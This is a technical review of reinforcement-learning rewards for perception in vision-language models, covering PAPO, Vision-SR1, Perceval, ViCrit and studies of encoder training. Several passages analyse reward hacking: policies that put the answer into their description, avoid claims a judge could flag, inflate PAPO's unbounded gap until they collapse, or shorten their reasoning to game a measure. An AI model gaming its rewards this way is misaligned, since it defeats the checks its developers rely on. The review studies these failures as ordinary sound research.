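The description reward contributed 2.9 of the 6.2 points, and two thirds of that came from HallusionBench. Training on answers alone had lowered the score there from 43.8 to 37.7, and the description reward raised it to 47.2. On the other four benchmarks it added between 0.7 and 2.0 points. The pattern was stronger in a 3B model, whose HallusionBench score fell from 48.0 to 28.3 with the answer reward alone and reached 51.8 with the description reward. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing the drop in HallusionBench scores that answer-only training caused.

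The comparison changes the output format as well as the reward, because the models trained on answers alone didn't have to write a description. When Just and colleagues instead trained with SFT on GPT-4o's descriptions and solutions, the HallusionBench score rose to 52.3, higher than with the description reward, though the overall average was only 64.9. For HallusionBench, access to GPT-4o may matter as much as the choice of reinforcement learning.

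The researchers also had GPT-4o check the reasoning in training responses with correct answers. It found flaws in 41% of them under the answer reward and 33% under the hard gate. Because GPT-4o was also the judge in training, some of this drop may come from text that suits GPT-4o rather than from better reasoning. The quality of the judge mattered. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged its own descriptions, the average was 65.2, and the gain over the answer reward was less than a third of the gain with GPT-4o as judge.

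Under an all-or-nothing verdict, a description with 20 true statements and one false one gets no reward, so the policy does best to mention only what the question needs. This discourages the padding that keyword rewards encourage. The policy can still exploit any kind of error that GPT-4o regularly overlooks.

### Answering again without the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, avoid an outside judge. Their method, Vision-SR1, has the policy write a description $c$, then its reasoning and an answer. The same model then receives the question $q$ and the description, but not the image, and answers again. The description earns

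$$r_{\mathrm{visual}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_\theta(c,q)$ is the second answer and $a^*$ the correct one. The total reward adds this to the ordinary answer reward with equal weight.

To isolate the effect of the second-pass reward, the researchers trained the same models in the same format without it. Adding the reward raised the average over eight benchmarks from 51.5 to 52.9 for a 3B model and from 57.7 to 58.8 for a 7B model. The gains on HallusionBench were larger, at 2.5 and 3.4 points.

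The policy can put the answer in the description. For the triangle with sides of 6 and 8, the description "a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8" lets the second pass work out the longest side. With "the longest side is 10", the second pass is more likely to answer correctly because it only has to copy the number. The instructions tell the policy to put visual information in the description and reasoning afterwards, but the reward doesn't enforce this. If the policy solves the problem inside the description, the second reward measures the same thing as the first. A false description also earns full credit if it leads to the right option. On a yes-or-no question, an uninformative description earns full credit about half the time.

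Li and colleagues also looked for correct answers that the policy's description doesn't support. They gave each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted the cases where the policy had answered correctly but Gemini could not. They call the share of such cases the language shortcut rate, and report that the second-pass reward lowered it from 7.6% to 5.6% for the 3B model and from 7.9% to 6.7% for the 7B model.

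The benchmark scores behind these averages are less convincing. For the 3B model, they average 5.7 without the reward and 5.8 with it, so there was no reduction. Two of the eight columns also seem to contain fractions instead of percentages, but converting them doesn't produce a reduction. For the 7B model, almost all of the difference comes from MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. The rate rose on four of the other seven benchmarks.

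More importantly, this measure can't detect a description that contains the answer. Given "the longest side is 10", Gemini would answer correctly and count the description as sufficient. A better test would give the second pass a different question about the same image, one that the policy wasn't given when it wrote the description. CapRL is less vulnerable because it tests each caption with several questions.

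Just and colleagues criticise the second-pass reward as an indirect signal that may miss perception errors. When they tested the released Vision-SR1 model, it averaged 65.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 62.6 for the untrained model. They didn't reproduce the improvement on HallusionBench, where Vision-SR1 scored 43.2, slightly below the untrained model's 43.8. However, test set-ups differ a great deal, since Li and colleagues measured 51.7 for the same untrained model on HallusionBench.

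### Penalising individual false claims

All these rewards give one number to a whole description or solution. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, instead try to penalise the specific words that are wrong. Their judge model, Perceval, compares each claim a response makes about the image with the image itself and returns the exact phrases it marks as false. They trained it by supervised fine-tuning on responses from Qwen2.5-VL that a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had checked.

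A program finds the returned phrases in the response and lowers the advantage of their tokens:

$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|,$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a token in a flagged phrase and 0 elsewhere. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In a response with an advantage of −1, flagged tokens get −1.1. In a response with an advantage of +1, they get +0.9, so training still makes the false claim more likely, only slightly less so than the words around it. The penalty also vanishes when every response in a group has the same reward.

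Perceval raised accuracy on V*, which tests fine details in large images, from 80.1% with GRPO to 83.2% for a 3B model, and from 84.3% to 86.4% for a 7B model. V* has only 191 images, so the gains are six and four questions. GRPO alone had already added about 20 points. MathVision scores rose by three points at both sizes, although Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions during training. Scores on ChartQA, which asks about charts, rose by 3.2 points for the 3B model and fell by 0.7 for the 7B model.

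With a stronger penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.3), the 3B model scored 78.5% on V*, below plain GRPO. The researchers suggest that flagged phrases include many harmless words, which a heavy penalty also suppresses. With so few test images, chance could also explain part of the pattern.

Min and colleagues tested for reward hacking by tracking the share of training responses in which Perceval found an error. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that the plateau indicates real improvement, because a policy that was learning to evade Perceval would have kept lowering the share. But a policy could also produce a plateau by learning a few phrasings that Perceval misses and then finding no new ones, and a policy that kept getting better at perception would keep lowering the share. Perceval can't detect the errors it misses, so people or a different judge need to check the responses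 it passed. The most obvious way for a policy to avoid penalties is to make fewer claims about the image, since Perceval can't flag an error in a response that makes none.

Using Perceval after training gives better evidence that it finds real errors. When it flagged a phrase, the researchers cut the response just before it and had the 3B policy write the rest again. With up to 16 rounds of this, accuracy on V* reached 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers. Cutting at random points would probably not help this much.

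### Tasks with a built-in answer

Some projects use tasks with known answers so that they don't have to judge descriptions. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from detailed captions written by people, averaging 196 words. GPT-4 changed one phrase in each, for example by replacing an object with a similar-looking one. The policy receives the image and the altered caption and must name the wrong phrase. A program compares the policy's reply with the planted error. A match earns 0.9, and correct format earns another 0.1.

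This reward is hard to fake because no judge model has to interpret the reply, and a long caption contains so many phrases that guessing rarely works. The policy doesn't write a description, so it can't gain reward through vague or padded text.

The policy could still use two shortcuts. First, the program accepts extra words around the planted phrase if the policy copies them exactly, so a reply that copied the entire caption would also match. The trained models evidently didn't rely on this, since the 7B model improved on a separate test that requires the exact phrase. Second, the policy may be able to find the error from the text alone. If a caption mentions a dog twice and GPT-4 changes only one mention to a fox, a careful reader can find the contradiction without the image. Training or testing with the images hidden would show how often that happens.

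Training on this task alone raised the average score across eight general benchmarks from 50.6 to 53.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 59.8 to 63.2 for the 72B version. The share of captions of everyday photographs that mentioned nonexistent objects fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the 7B model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues compared these models with versions that had not had this training, but not with models trained on a different task for the same time, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general.

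They also wrote a test of 607 planted errors, which people checked by hand. It shows that even success on the training task was uneven:

| Type of planted error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23.8% | 46.3% | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| Count | 12.5% | 38.8% | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Position | 9.9% | 6.2% | 28.4% | 17.3% |
| Text in the image | 45.6% | 21.5% | 54.4% | 25.3% |
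| All eight types | 21.9% | 35.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Both models became about half as good at finding errors in text, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the training data. The results also cast doubt on whether better error-finding improved the general benchmark scores, because the 72B model gained more on those benchmarks than the 7B model did, despite hardly improving at finding errors overall. The two kinds of score have a correlation of 0.96 across ordinary open models, but that doesn't show that better error-finding causes better general performance.

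*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes puzzles from the images themselves, so it needs no captions or annotators. The puzzles follow older methods for training vision models without labels. In the rotation task, a program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the policy states the angle. In the position task, the policy states which quarter of the image a patch came from. A jigsaw task shuffles four pieces, and a contrastive task shows two altered pictures and asks whether they come from the same original. The correct answer is known because the program made the change, so a wrong description gets no reward, however well written it is.

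A policy can still solve a puzzle with less perception than the puzzle's designers hoped. It can often tell which way up a photograph goes from the sky or a standing person, without counting objects or reading a label. In the contrastive task, it may only need to notice similar colours, and a random guess is right half the time.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the effect on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, depended on the puzzle:

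| Training task | MMBench average | Questions about relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 41.5 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Position | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| Contrastive | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the success of the rotation task to the model's strong bias towards upright objects. Before training, the model recognised rotations barely better than chance, so it had much to learn. They suspect that the contrastive task failed because its alterations were too mild, and stronger alterations recovered much of the loss.

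But the most striking gain, on questions about relations, was 32 to 39 points for all four tasks, including the one that lowered the average, so a skill specific to rotated images can't explain it. The untrained model may have had trouble with the form of these questions, which any of the four runs could have corrected.

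## Rewards for depending on the image

Rewards for descriptions need something to check the text against, such as a list of facts, a judge model or a planted error. Wang and colleagues developed perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO) to address the perception errors that remained after GRPO. PAPO needs only the questions and final answers that GRPO already uses. It measures how strongly an answer depends on the image and trains the model to strengthen that dependence.

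### Two views of the same image

The policy first answers a question with the full image. A program then blacks out a random 60% of the image's patches, and the policy computes the probability of that same answer given the masked image, without generating a new answer. If the answer contains "the side is 6" and the mask covers the label for that side, the probability of "6" should fall, while the probability of "therefore" should hardly change.

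Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy given the full image and $\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}$ the same policy given the masked one. The objective, which training maximises, is

$$J_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}\big) - \eta_1 H(\pi_\theta) - \eta_2 H(\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}).$$

The first term is the GRPO objective with an outcome reward, usually including the KL penalty. The second term measures the gap between the two views as the average log ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to the sampled tokens under each view. Its weight $\gamma$ is typically 0.01 or 0.02. The last two terms, the double entropy loss, keep the model's predictions sharp under both views by penalising entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Wang and colleagues added these two terms only where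 training was unstable.

Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best, and random masking worked better than covering the most salient objects. Blacking out the whole image helped less, because the policy could then widen the gap by reacting to the presence of an image, regardless of its content. The extra computation raised the time per training step from 259 to 367 seconds for the 7B model.

### A gap with no upper limit

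Suppose the policy gives "6" a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with the masked one. The log ratio is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.1. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.1, but lowering the 0.3 to 0.001 would increase the log ratio to 6.8, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lowering it makes the model worse at guessing without the full image but no better at reading the full image.

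The same weights produce both predictions, so distorting one can ruin the other. Wang and colleagues found that training collapsed under several settings:

| Setting | Gap weight $\gamma$ | Double entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.02 | None | Stable |
| 3B | 0.04 | With or without | Collapse |
| 7B | 0.01 | None | Stable |
| 7B | 0.02 | None | Collapse |
| 7B | 0.02 | Weight 0.01 | Late collapse |
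| 7B | 0.02 | Weight 0.03 or 0.05 | Stable |
| No KL penalty | 0.01 | Weight 0.03 | Stable |
| No KL penalty | 0.02 | Yes | Collapse |

At a gap weight of 0.04, the 3B model averaged 34.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 47.9 with plain GRPO. Larger models collapsed at lower weights, and blacking out the whole image made the models collapse sooner.

Several measurements can serve as warning signs of over-optimisation. The share of tokens whose probability has risen past GRPO's clipping limit increases early, and entropy rises under both views. The perception loss drops sharply as the answer reward falls, presumably because the loss subtracts the gap, which is growing out of control.

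A collapsed 7B model often began a geometry solution with relevant text, then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% lower than the GRPO model's for how well they addressed the question. The rewarded gap also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which suggests that the policy was exploiting it by writing unpredictable text. When *Evidence-RL* (2026) retrained PAPO on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the model instead fell into repetitive loops. 58% of its responses reached the 24,000-token limit, and its average score fell 21.4 points below the untrained model's.

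Average scores can hide a collapse. The 7B run with an entropy weight of 0.01 collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4, above GRPO's 58.8. Its counting score had risen from 73.9 to 92.5, while its other scores averaged 1.7 points lower than GRPO's.

A rough calculation suggests why the double entropy loss helps. Wang and colleagues compute entropy from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, so lowering a masked probability from 0.3 to 0.001 adds 5.7 to both the log ratio and the masked entropy. With a gap weight of 0.02, the larger log ratio adds 0.11 to the objective. The entropy penalty subtracts 0.06 at a weight of 0.01, leaving a net gain, but subtracts 0.17 at a weight of 0.03, leaving a net loss.

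This explanation fits the three entropy weights tested at 7B, but it can't be complete. Penalising only the entropy under the full image prevented the collapse, while penalising only the masked entropy delayed it. Keeping entropy low under the full image therefore seems to matter more than keeping it low under the masked one. A stronger KL penalty also prevented the collapse, but that model averaged 60.4, compared with 61.7 for the double entropy loss.

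### Gains over stable and unstable baselines

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% over models trained without the gap term. The largest is over a 7B model trained with DAPO, which drops the KL penalty. That baseline collapsed during training and finished below the 7B model trained with GRPO. The paper's appendix has fairer comparisons, shown here with the main ones for Qwen2.5-VL:

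| Baseline | Baseline score | PAPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.9 | 49.9 | +2.0 |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.8 | 61.7 | +2.9 |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.4 | 55.2 | +2.8 |
| DAPO, 7B (collapsed) | 55.0 | 63.2 | +8.2 |
| DAPO, 7B, with entropy loss | 62.3 | 63.2 | +0.9 |
| GRPO without KL penalty, 3B | 50.2 | 53.2 | +3.0 |
| GRPO without KL penalty, 7B | 61.3 | 61.5 | +0.2 |

An entropy loss alone recovered most of the 8.2 points, even though it only delayed the baseline's collapse. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO brought the 7B model almost level with PAPO. Much of PAPO's 2.9-point gain over ordinary GRPO at 7B came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose by 15.9 points, while the other scores rose by 1.3 points on average. The 3B results are more convincing, because the gain was similar with and without the KL penalty, and the first 3B comparison used no entropy loss.

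Other groups have found less benefit from PAPO. Cho and colleagues retrained models with both methods on geometry problems. At 3B, PAPO averaged 35.5 and GRPO 35.2; at 7B, PAPO averaged 41.1 and GRPO 42.0. They were proposing a competing method and may not have tuned PAPO's weights as carefully as its developers did.

Wang and colleagues also report 30.5% fewer perception errors in their manual error analysis. In a follow-up on 60 questions where the GRPO model had made such errors, PAPO answered 41% correctly, still misperceived the image in 24% and made another kind of error in 25%. The published shares add up to only 90%. Because they chose questions the GRPO model had got wrong, sampling that model again would probably have shown some improvement too. They would also need to count the questions where PAPO introduced a new perception error.

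### Contrasting harmless and harmful changes

PAPO widens the gap for every token of every answer, including wrong ones. If the policy misreads the 6 as an 8, assigning "8" a probability of 0.9 given the full image and 0.3 given the masked one, the log ratio is again 1.1, so the term strengthens the misreading as much as it would a correct reading. *CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and proposes a method that partly addresses it.

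Their method compares the original image with two altered versions. One keeps the relevant information, for example by shifting the colours or rotating the picture by up to ten degrees. The other removes most of it, by masking 80% of the patches or cropping the image to 30% of its area. Let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the KL divergences between the policy's prediction for the original and its predictions for these two versions. The loss for a token is

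$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-D^+/\tau}}{e^{-D^+/\tau}+e^{-D^-/\tau}},$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.1. The loss falls when the policy reacts strongly to missing information and weakly to harmless changes. Suppose $D^+$ is 0.05. If $D^-$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.20. Increasing $D^-$ to 0.5 lowers it to 0.01, and any further increase gains almost nothing because the loss can't go below zero. This removes the unlimited incentive that PAPO's gap creates.

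The researchers checked the alterations on the untrained 7B model. Harmless alterations lowered its average accuracy from 42.1% to between 40.7% and 41.4%, while destructive ones lowered it to about 27%.

The loss applies only to the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most when the information disappears, and only in answers with a positive advantage. *PRPO* (2026) similarly argues that PAPO dilutes its signal by treating all tokens alike, since only a few depend on the image. In an experiment with a 3B model trained on geometry problems, Rezaei and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

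| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7% |
| With the contrastive loss on all tokens | 35.0% |
| On image-dependent tokens only | 36.6% |
| On image-dependent tokens in better answers only | 38.6% |

The largest gain came from excluding the worse answers, which adds information about correctness that the contrast lacks. The filter still keeps answers that misread the image but are correct by luck. The choice of tokens also mattered a great deal. Using only the top 5% instead of the top half lowered accuracy to 31.6%, below plain GRPO.

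In the main experiments, with more varied training data, the method raised the average over seven benchmarks from 37.8 with GRPO to 40.0 at 3B, and from 46.7 to 48.2 at 7B. Extra computation doesn't explain all of the 3B gain. On four of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 39.5 after twice its usual training time, while the new method averaged 40.5 with 39% more time. PAPO averaged 38.1 at 3B. At 7B, the paper reports an average of 46.8 for PAPO, but its seven scores average 45.9, slightly below GRPO.

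### Degrading the image instead of masking it

*Q-Hawkeye* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied PAPO's idea to rating the technical quality of photographs from 1 to 5. It replaced the masked image with one degraded by noise, blur, compression or darkening. GPT-4o checked that each change was visible, and people checked the pairs it couldn't tell apart. The method kept the double entropy loss and the rest of the gap term unchanged.

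| Training | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.748 |
| GRPO with gap between original and masked image | 0.708 |
| GRPO with gap between original and degraded image | 0.789 |

Masking did worse than having no gap term, with a lower correlation on all eight datasets. One dataset accounted for more than half of the total drop, so the average somewhat exaggerates the usual effect. Xie and colleagues explain that masking removes objects from the picture, whereas the model needs to notice changes in quality, such as blur.

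The model's ratings of original and degraded photographs moved apart during training with the gap term and became more alike without it. The term doesn't specify which version should get the better rating, so a policy that preferred the blurred one could also satisfy it. The policy has to learn which version to prefer from the human ratings of ordinary photographs.

### Using the image and reading it correctly

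A model must depend on the image to answer correctly, unless the question or a good guess supplies the answer. Some evidence also links greater dependence to greater accuracy. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found that a 3B model invented fewer details where its tokens depended more on the image. PAPO also scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO on a benchmark for reading text in images, at both 3B and 7B. These results are consistent with a modest improvement in perception, but a correlation in an existing model may weaken once training rewards dependence directly.

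A model's dependence on the image can increase without any visual training. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model on geometry problems with grey rectangles in place of the figures. Before training, it solved 17.5% of the test problems with the real images and 9.0% with grey rectangles, a difference of 8.5 points. Afterwards it solved 30.0% and 10.4%, a difference of 19.6 points. It had probably become better at using what it could already read from the images.

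A model can also depend on the wrong part of the image. *Evidence-RL* gives the example of a question about how many wheels an unusual car has. One response gave the correct answer, four, by recognising a car and assuming it had the usual number. Another counted one wheel in front, two at the back and a spare. Masking most of the picture could change both responses, so a gap computed that way can't reliably distinguish them.

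*Evidence-RL* therefore blanks out only the visual vectors for the relevant object and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. It compares this drop with the drops from blanking out other regions of the same size, and gives a correct answer more reward if the relevant object causes a larger drop. In the car example, the response that counted the wheels scored 0.78 and the one that assumed four scored 0.11. Unlike PAPO, this method needs image annotations, in the form of object boxes.

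The difference was large on FREAK, a test of fine visual details that includes pictures contradicting common expectations, such as glasses with one arm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 12.2 before training, 12.8 with PAPO and 26.4 with the new reward. PAPO helped much more with ordinary counting, raising accuracy from 81.8% to 90.9%, so its benefits may be greatest where images match common expectations.

The policy could game even this more specific reward. One version averaged the measure over the whole chain of reasoning, and the policy raised the average by leaving out words that didn't depend on the object. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. Scoring only the final answer removed this option.

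Ye and colleagues use a test that is harder to pass by chance. They keep the question the same and change one fact in the picture. For example, they move the lowest point in a plot from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct x-coordinate changes from −1 to 6. The model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. It fails if it ignores the picture, or if it detects the change but misreads the new position.

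## Which parts of the model the training changes

Training can make a VLM better at reading plots by improving its vision encoder or by teaching its language model to make better use of the same image vectors. The reward depends only on the text of the answer, but each update works backwards from that text through the language model and the projector to the encoder. Developers can let the update change the encoder's weights or freeze them.

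### Training the encoder or freezing it

One reason to train everything together is that no reward can restore details that a frozen encoder discards, as may have happened with the blue boat in the captioning experiments. But all tasks share one encoder, so a change that helps with boxes may harm reading or counting, which is a reason to freeze it.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, surveyed seven open-source programs for reinforcement learning on VLMs and found that four update the encoder and three freeze it. VLM-R1, by Shen and colleagues, is one of the four, but it also supports a frozen encoder and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights.

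The V-Triune team at MiniMax froze the encoder after comparing three versions of the same 7B training run, as *One RL to See Them All* describes. Training only the language model gave steady gains on COCO, and training only the encoder gave almost none. Training both made detection performance collapse after several dozen steps, whatever the hyperparameters. Gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, were more than ten times as large when the encoder was trained. They also grew as they passed back through the encoder, becoming five to ten times larger in its first layer than in its last. In the language model, they stayed even across layers.

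The team offers two possible explanations. The language model may struggle because it has to interpret image vectors that keep changing as the encoder trains. Or the encoder's original training, which matched whole images with captions, may have produced static features that suit reinforcement learning poorly. They suggest alternating between training the encoder and training the language model. A lower learning rate for the encoder might also help, since Pinto and colleagues trained theirs at a tenth of the normal rate in their captioning experiments without such a collapse.

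In the frozen runs, the encoder and projector stayed fixed, so every gain came from the language model. Detection improved, and the 7B model's accuracy on CountBench, a counting test, rose from 71.7% to 82.3%. Reading text improved by only 0.9 points, and finding elements in screenshots of professional software improved by 1.2. Both tasks depend on fine detail, so the frozen encoder may have limited them, but the training data could also explain the smaller gains.

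### Testing the encoder on its own

Song and colleagues examined what post-training does to the encoder itself. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) Most of their experiments use DPO, the preference method that Hein and colleagues tried on X-ray reports, and involve no perception metric. For a better answer $y^c$ and a worse answer $y^r$ to the same question about the same image, the loss is

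$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^r)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference.

In one of their examples, both answers begin by saying, in the same words, that there are curtains on the window. One then describes a floral pattern, while the other calls the curtains white. The shared opening contributes equally to both logarithms and cancels out, so the whole update comes from the words that follow, which describe the curtains' appearance. SFT on the better answer also trains the model to repeat the opening.

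This fits the researchers' explanation that contrasting two answers gives the encoder a more precise signal. When they mapped the gradients onto the image, the DPO gradients were concentrated on the regions relevant to the question, while the SFT gradients were scattered. The two maps looked alike when the request was to describe a whole photograph.

The researchers built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and standard encoders, trained them on about 3 million examples, and then post-trained all the weights on 20,000 preference pairs. SFT used only the better answer in each pair. They then detached and froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. They tested the encoder on naming the main object in ImageNet photographs and on segmentation, in which a small network labels each patch of an image. They later added a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using the VLM-R1 code.

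| Model | Post-training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L encoder | SFT | 48.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L encoder | DPO | 50.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SFT | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 53.9 | 35.5 |

The encoder scored about two points higher on ImageNet after DPO or GRPO than after SFT. The size of the language model mattered more. An encoder trained with a 7B language model and DPO scored 4.4 points higher than the same encoder trained with a 0.5B one.

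The GRPO run comes closest of these experiments to training with a perception reward, because it used the VLM-R1 code, which was written mainly for locating objects, but Song and colleagues don't name the reward. They trained for 1,500 steps and report no collapse, which suggests the instability in V-Triune isn't inevitable.

### Whether reinforcement learning helped or SFT did harm

All these differences are between two kinds of post-training, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning improved the encoder or SFT made it worse. The GRPO comparison includes no scores for the untrained model.

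An experiment with less data suggests that SFT did some of the harm. After training on only 3,000 examples, a 1.5B model averaged 60.4 on 16 benchmarks with DPO and 56.4 with SFT. At the batch size Song and colleagues used, one pass through 3,000 examples is about 12 updates, which is unlikely to have taught the DPO model much. On questions about the 3D arrangement of objects, the DPO model scored 57.2 and the SFT model 41.7, but the SFT model reached 59.1 when trained on 40,000 examples. SFT seems to have first disrupted the model and then repaired it, and the encoder may have gone through something similar.

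The style of the training answers also affected the comparison. Some contained long reasoning with special markers, which the models had not seen before. In a 3B model, removing these answers cut DPO's lead over SFT on charts and text reading from 3.3 points to 0.3, but its lead on vision-centred questions, such as comparing positions and distances, went from 2.2 points to 2.5. The advantage on charts therefore seems to come in large part from how SFT handles unfamiliar answers, but this does not explain the advantage on spatial questions.

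The difference between DPO and SFT extends beyond vision. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, the 1.5B model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after SFT, even though all the post-training data came from image questions. On arithmetic word problems, the two were about equal. Song and colleagues suggest that their data overlaps with MMLU's subjects. But the SFT model trained on the same correct answers, so overlap alone can't explain a 12-point gap, and the SFT model may have forgotten more. Because the language model can differ this much, benchmark scores for the whole VLM are weak evidence about its encoder.

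### Reusing the trained encoder

If preference training improves an encoder, developers could use it to prepare encoders for other models. Song and colleagues call this PIVOT (Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization). They attach an existing encoder to a small language model, train the pair on 3 million examples and then on 20,000 preference pairs, and detach the encoder. This takes 18 hours on eight H100 processors. To test the encoder, they froze it, connected it to a fresh 1.5B language model and trained that model on 737,000 examples. The table gives the average over 16 benchmarks. In the middle column, SFT replaces DPO in the last stage of PIVOT.

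| Encoder | Original | Retrained, SFT only | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

More than half of each gain comes from simply retraining with a language model, and DPO adds between 1.0 and 1.3 points. Song and colleagues emphasise that the smaller SigLIP 2 encoder with PIVOT beats the original version of the larger one. This is useful for choosing an encoder, but the larger encoder reaches almost the same score after retraining with SFT alone.

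The gain also depends on how the new VLM is trained. When the researchers trained all its weights, including the encoder's, PIVOT's advantage over the original encoder shrank to 0.7 points. They also kept one layer of the old projector, which may explain some of the gain. Their ablation lists an average of 52.4 for the PIVOT encoder with an entirely new projector, exactly the same as the original encoder's score. Either the old projector layer accounts for the gain, or that row actually describes the original encoder.

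### What small probes can read from each layer

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the encoder in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments, including FrozenLake, where the model sees a grid from above and must reach a goal without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets. The main reward was an outcome reward for completing the task, not a perception reward. Over 150 steps, success rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

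The researchers also asked the model simple questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points over training, while SFT on expert play did not improve it. To find out where the gain came from, they trained probes on 11 checkpoints. A probe is a small neural network trained to predict a fact, here the number of holes or boxes, from the vectors at one point in the model.

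| Location of the probe | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder output | 65.6–68.9% throughout | 20.7–23.6% throughout |
| Middle layer of the language model | 80.6% → 91.7% | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Final layer of the language model | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

The encoder's probe results stayed flat while the language model's rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved how the model uses visual information rather than how it extracts it. A similar run with Qwen3-VL-4B in FrozenLake showed the same pattern. The encoder probe stayed between 70.6% and 74.4%, while the middle-layer probe rose from 78.9% to 85.0%.

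Their results from before training also support this reading. The probe on the final layer recovered the number of holes in 80.6% of the maps, but the model itself answered correctly on only 28.9%. Much of the information was therefore already available inside the model, which failed to turn it into correct answers.

The flat encoder result is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues say that SFT trained all the weights, but not whether the encoder was trainable during reinforcement learning. If it was frozen, its probe results could change only through random variation between probes.

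The test is also too coarse to detect a small change. Each score is based on 180 test images, a fifth of FrozenLake's 900, and has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. A two-point improvement, as large as the difference Song and colleagues found on ImageNet, could easily go unnoticed. The encoder may also have changed in ways unrelated to counting holes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable probe doesn't rule this out.

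A probe also does not measure all the information in a set of vectors. In Sokoban, the encoder probe was right about 21% of the time, not far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts, but a probe on the middle layer of the language model was right 48% of the time before training. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's vectors must have contained much more about the boxes than the encoder probe could extract. If training had added more information that was equally hard to extract, the encoder probe might have missed that too.

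### Directing attention to the image

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to attention, the mechanism by which each token in a language model draws information from other tokens. They divided the average attention an image token receives by the average for all tokens. This ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 during training, while the ratio for text tokens fell from 2.698 to 2.660.

The shift is small. If every token counts as either image or text, these figures imply that the image made up about 72% of the input and that its share of total attention rose from about 24.5% to 25.8%.

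To test whether attention matters, the researchers changed it directly in the untrained model. In each affected layer, they added a constant $\lambda$ to the scores of image tokens before the softmax, the step that converts scores into shares of attention:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\lambda M\right)V.$$

The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary attention score, $V$ holds the information that tokens pass on, and $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. The formula multiplies the attention weight of every image token, relative to text, by $e^\lambda$. It changes none of the model's parameters and adds no visual information.

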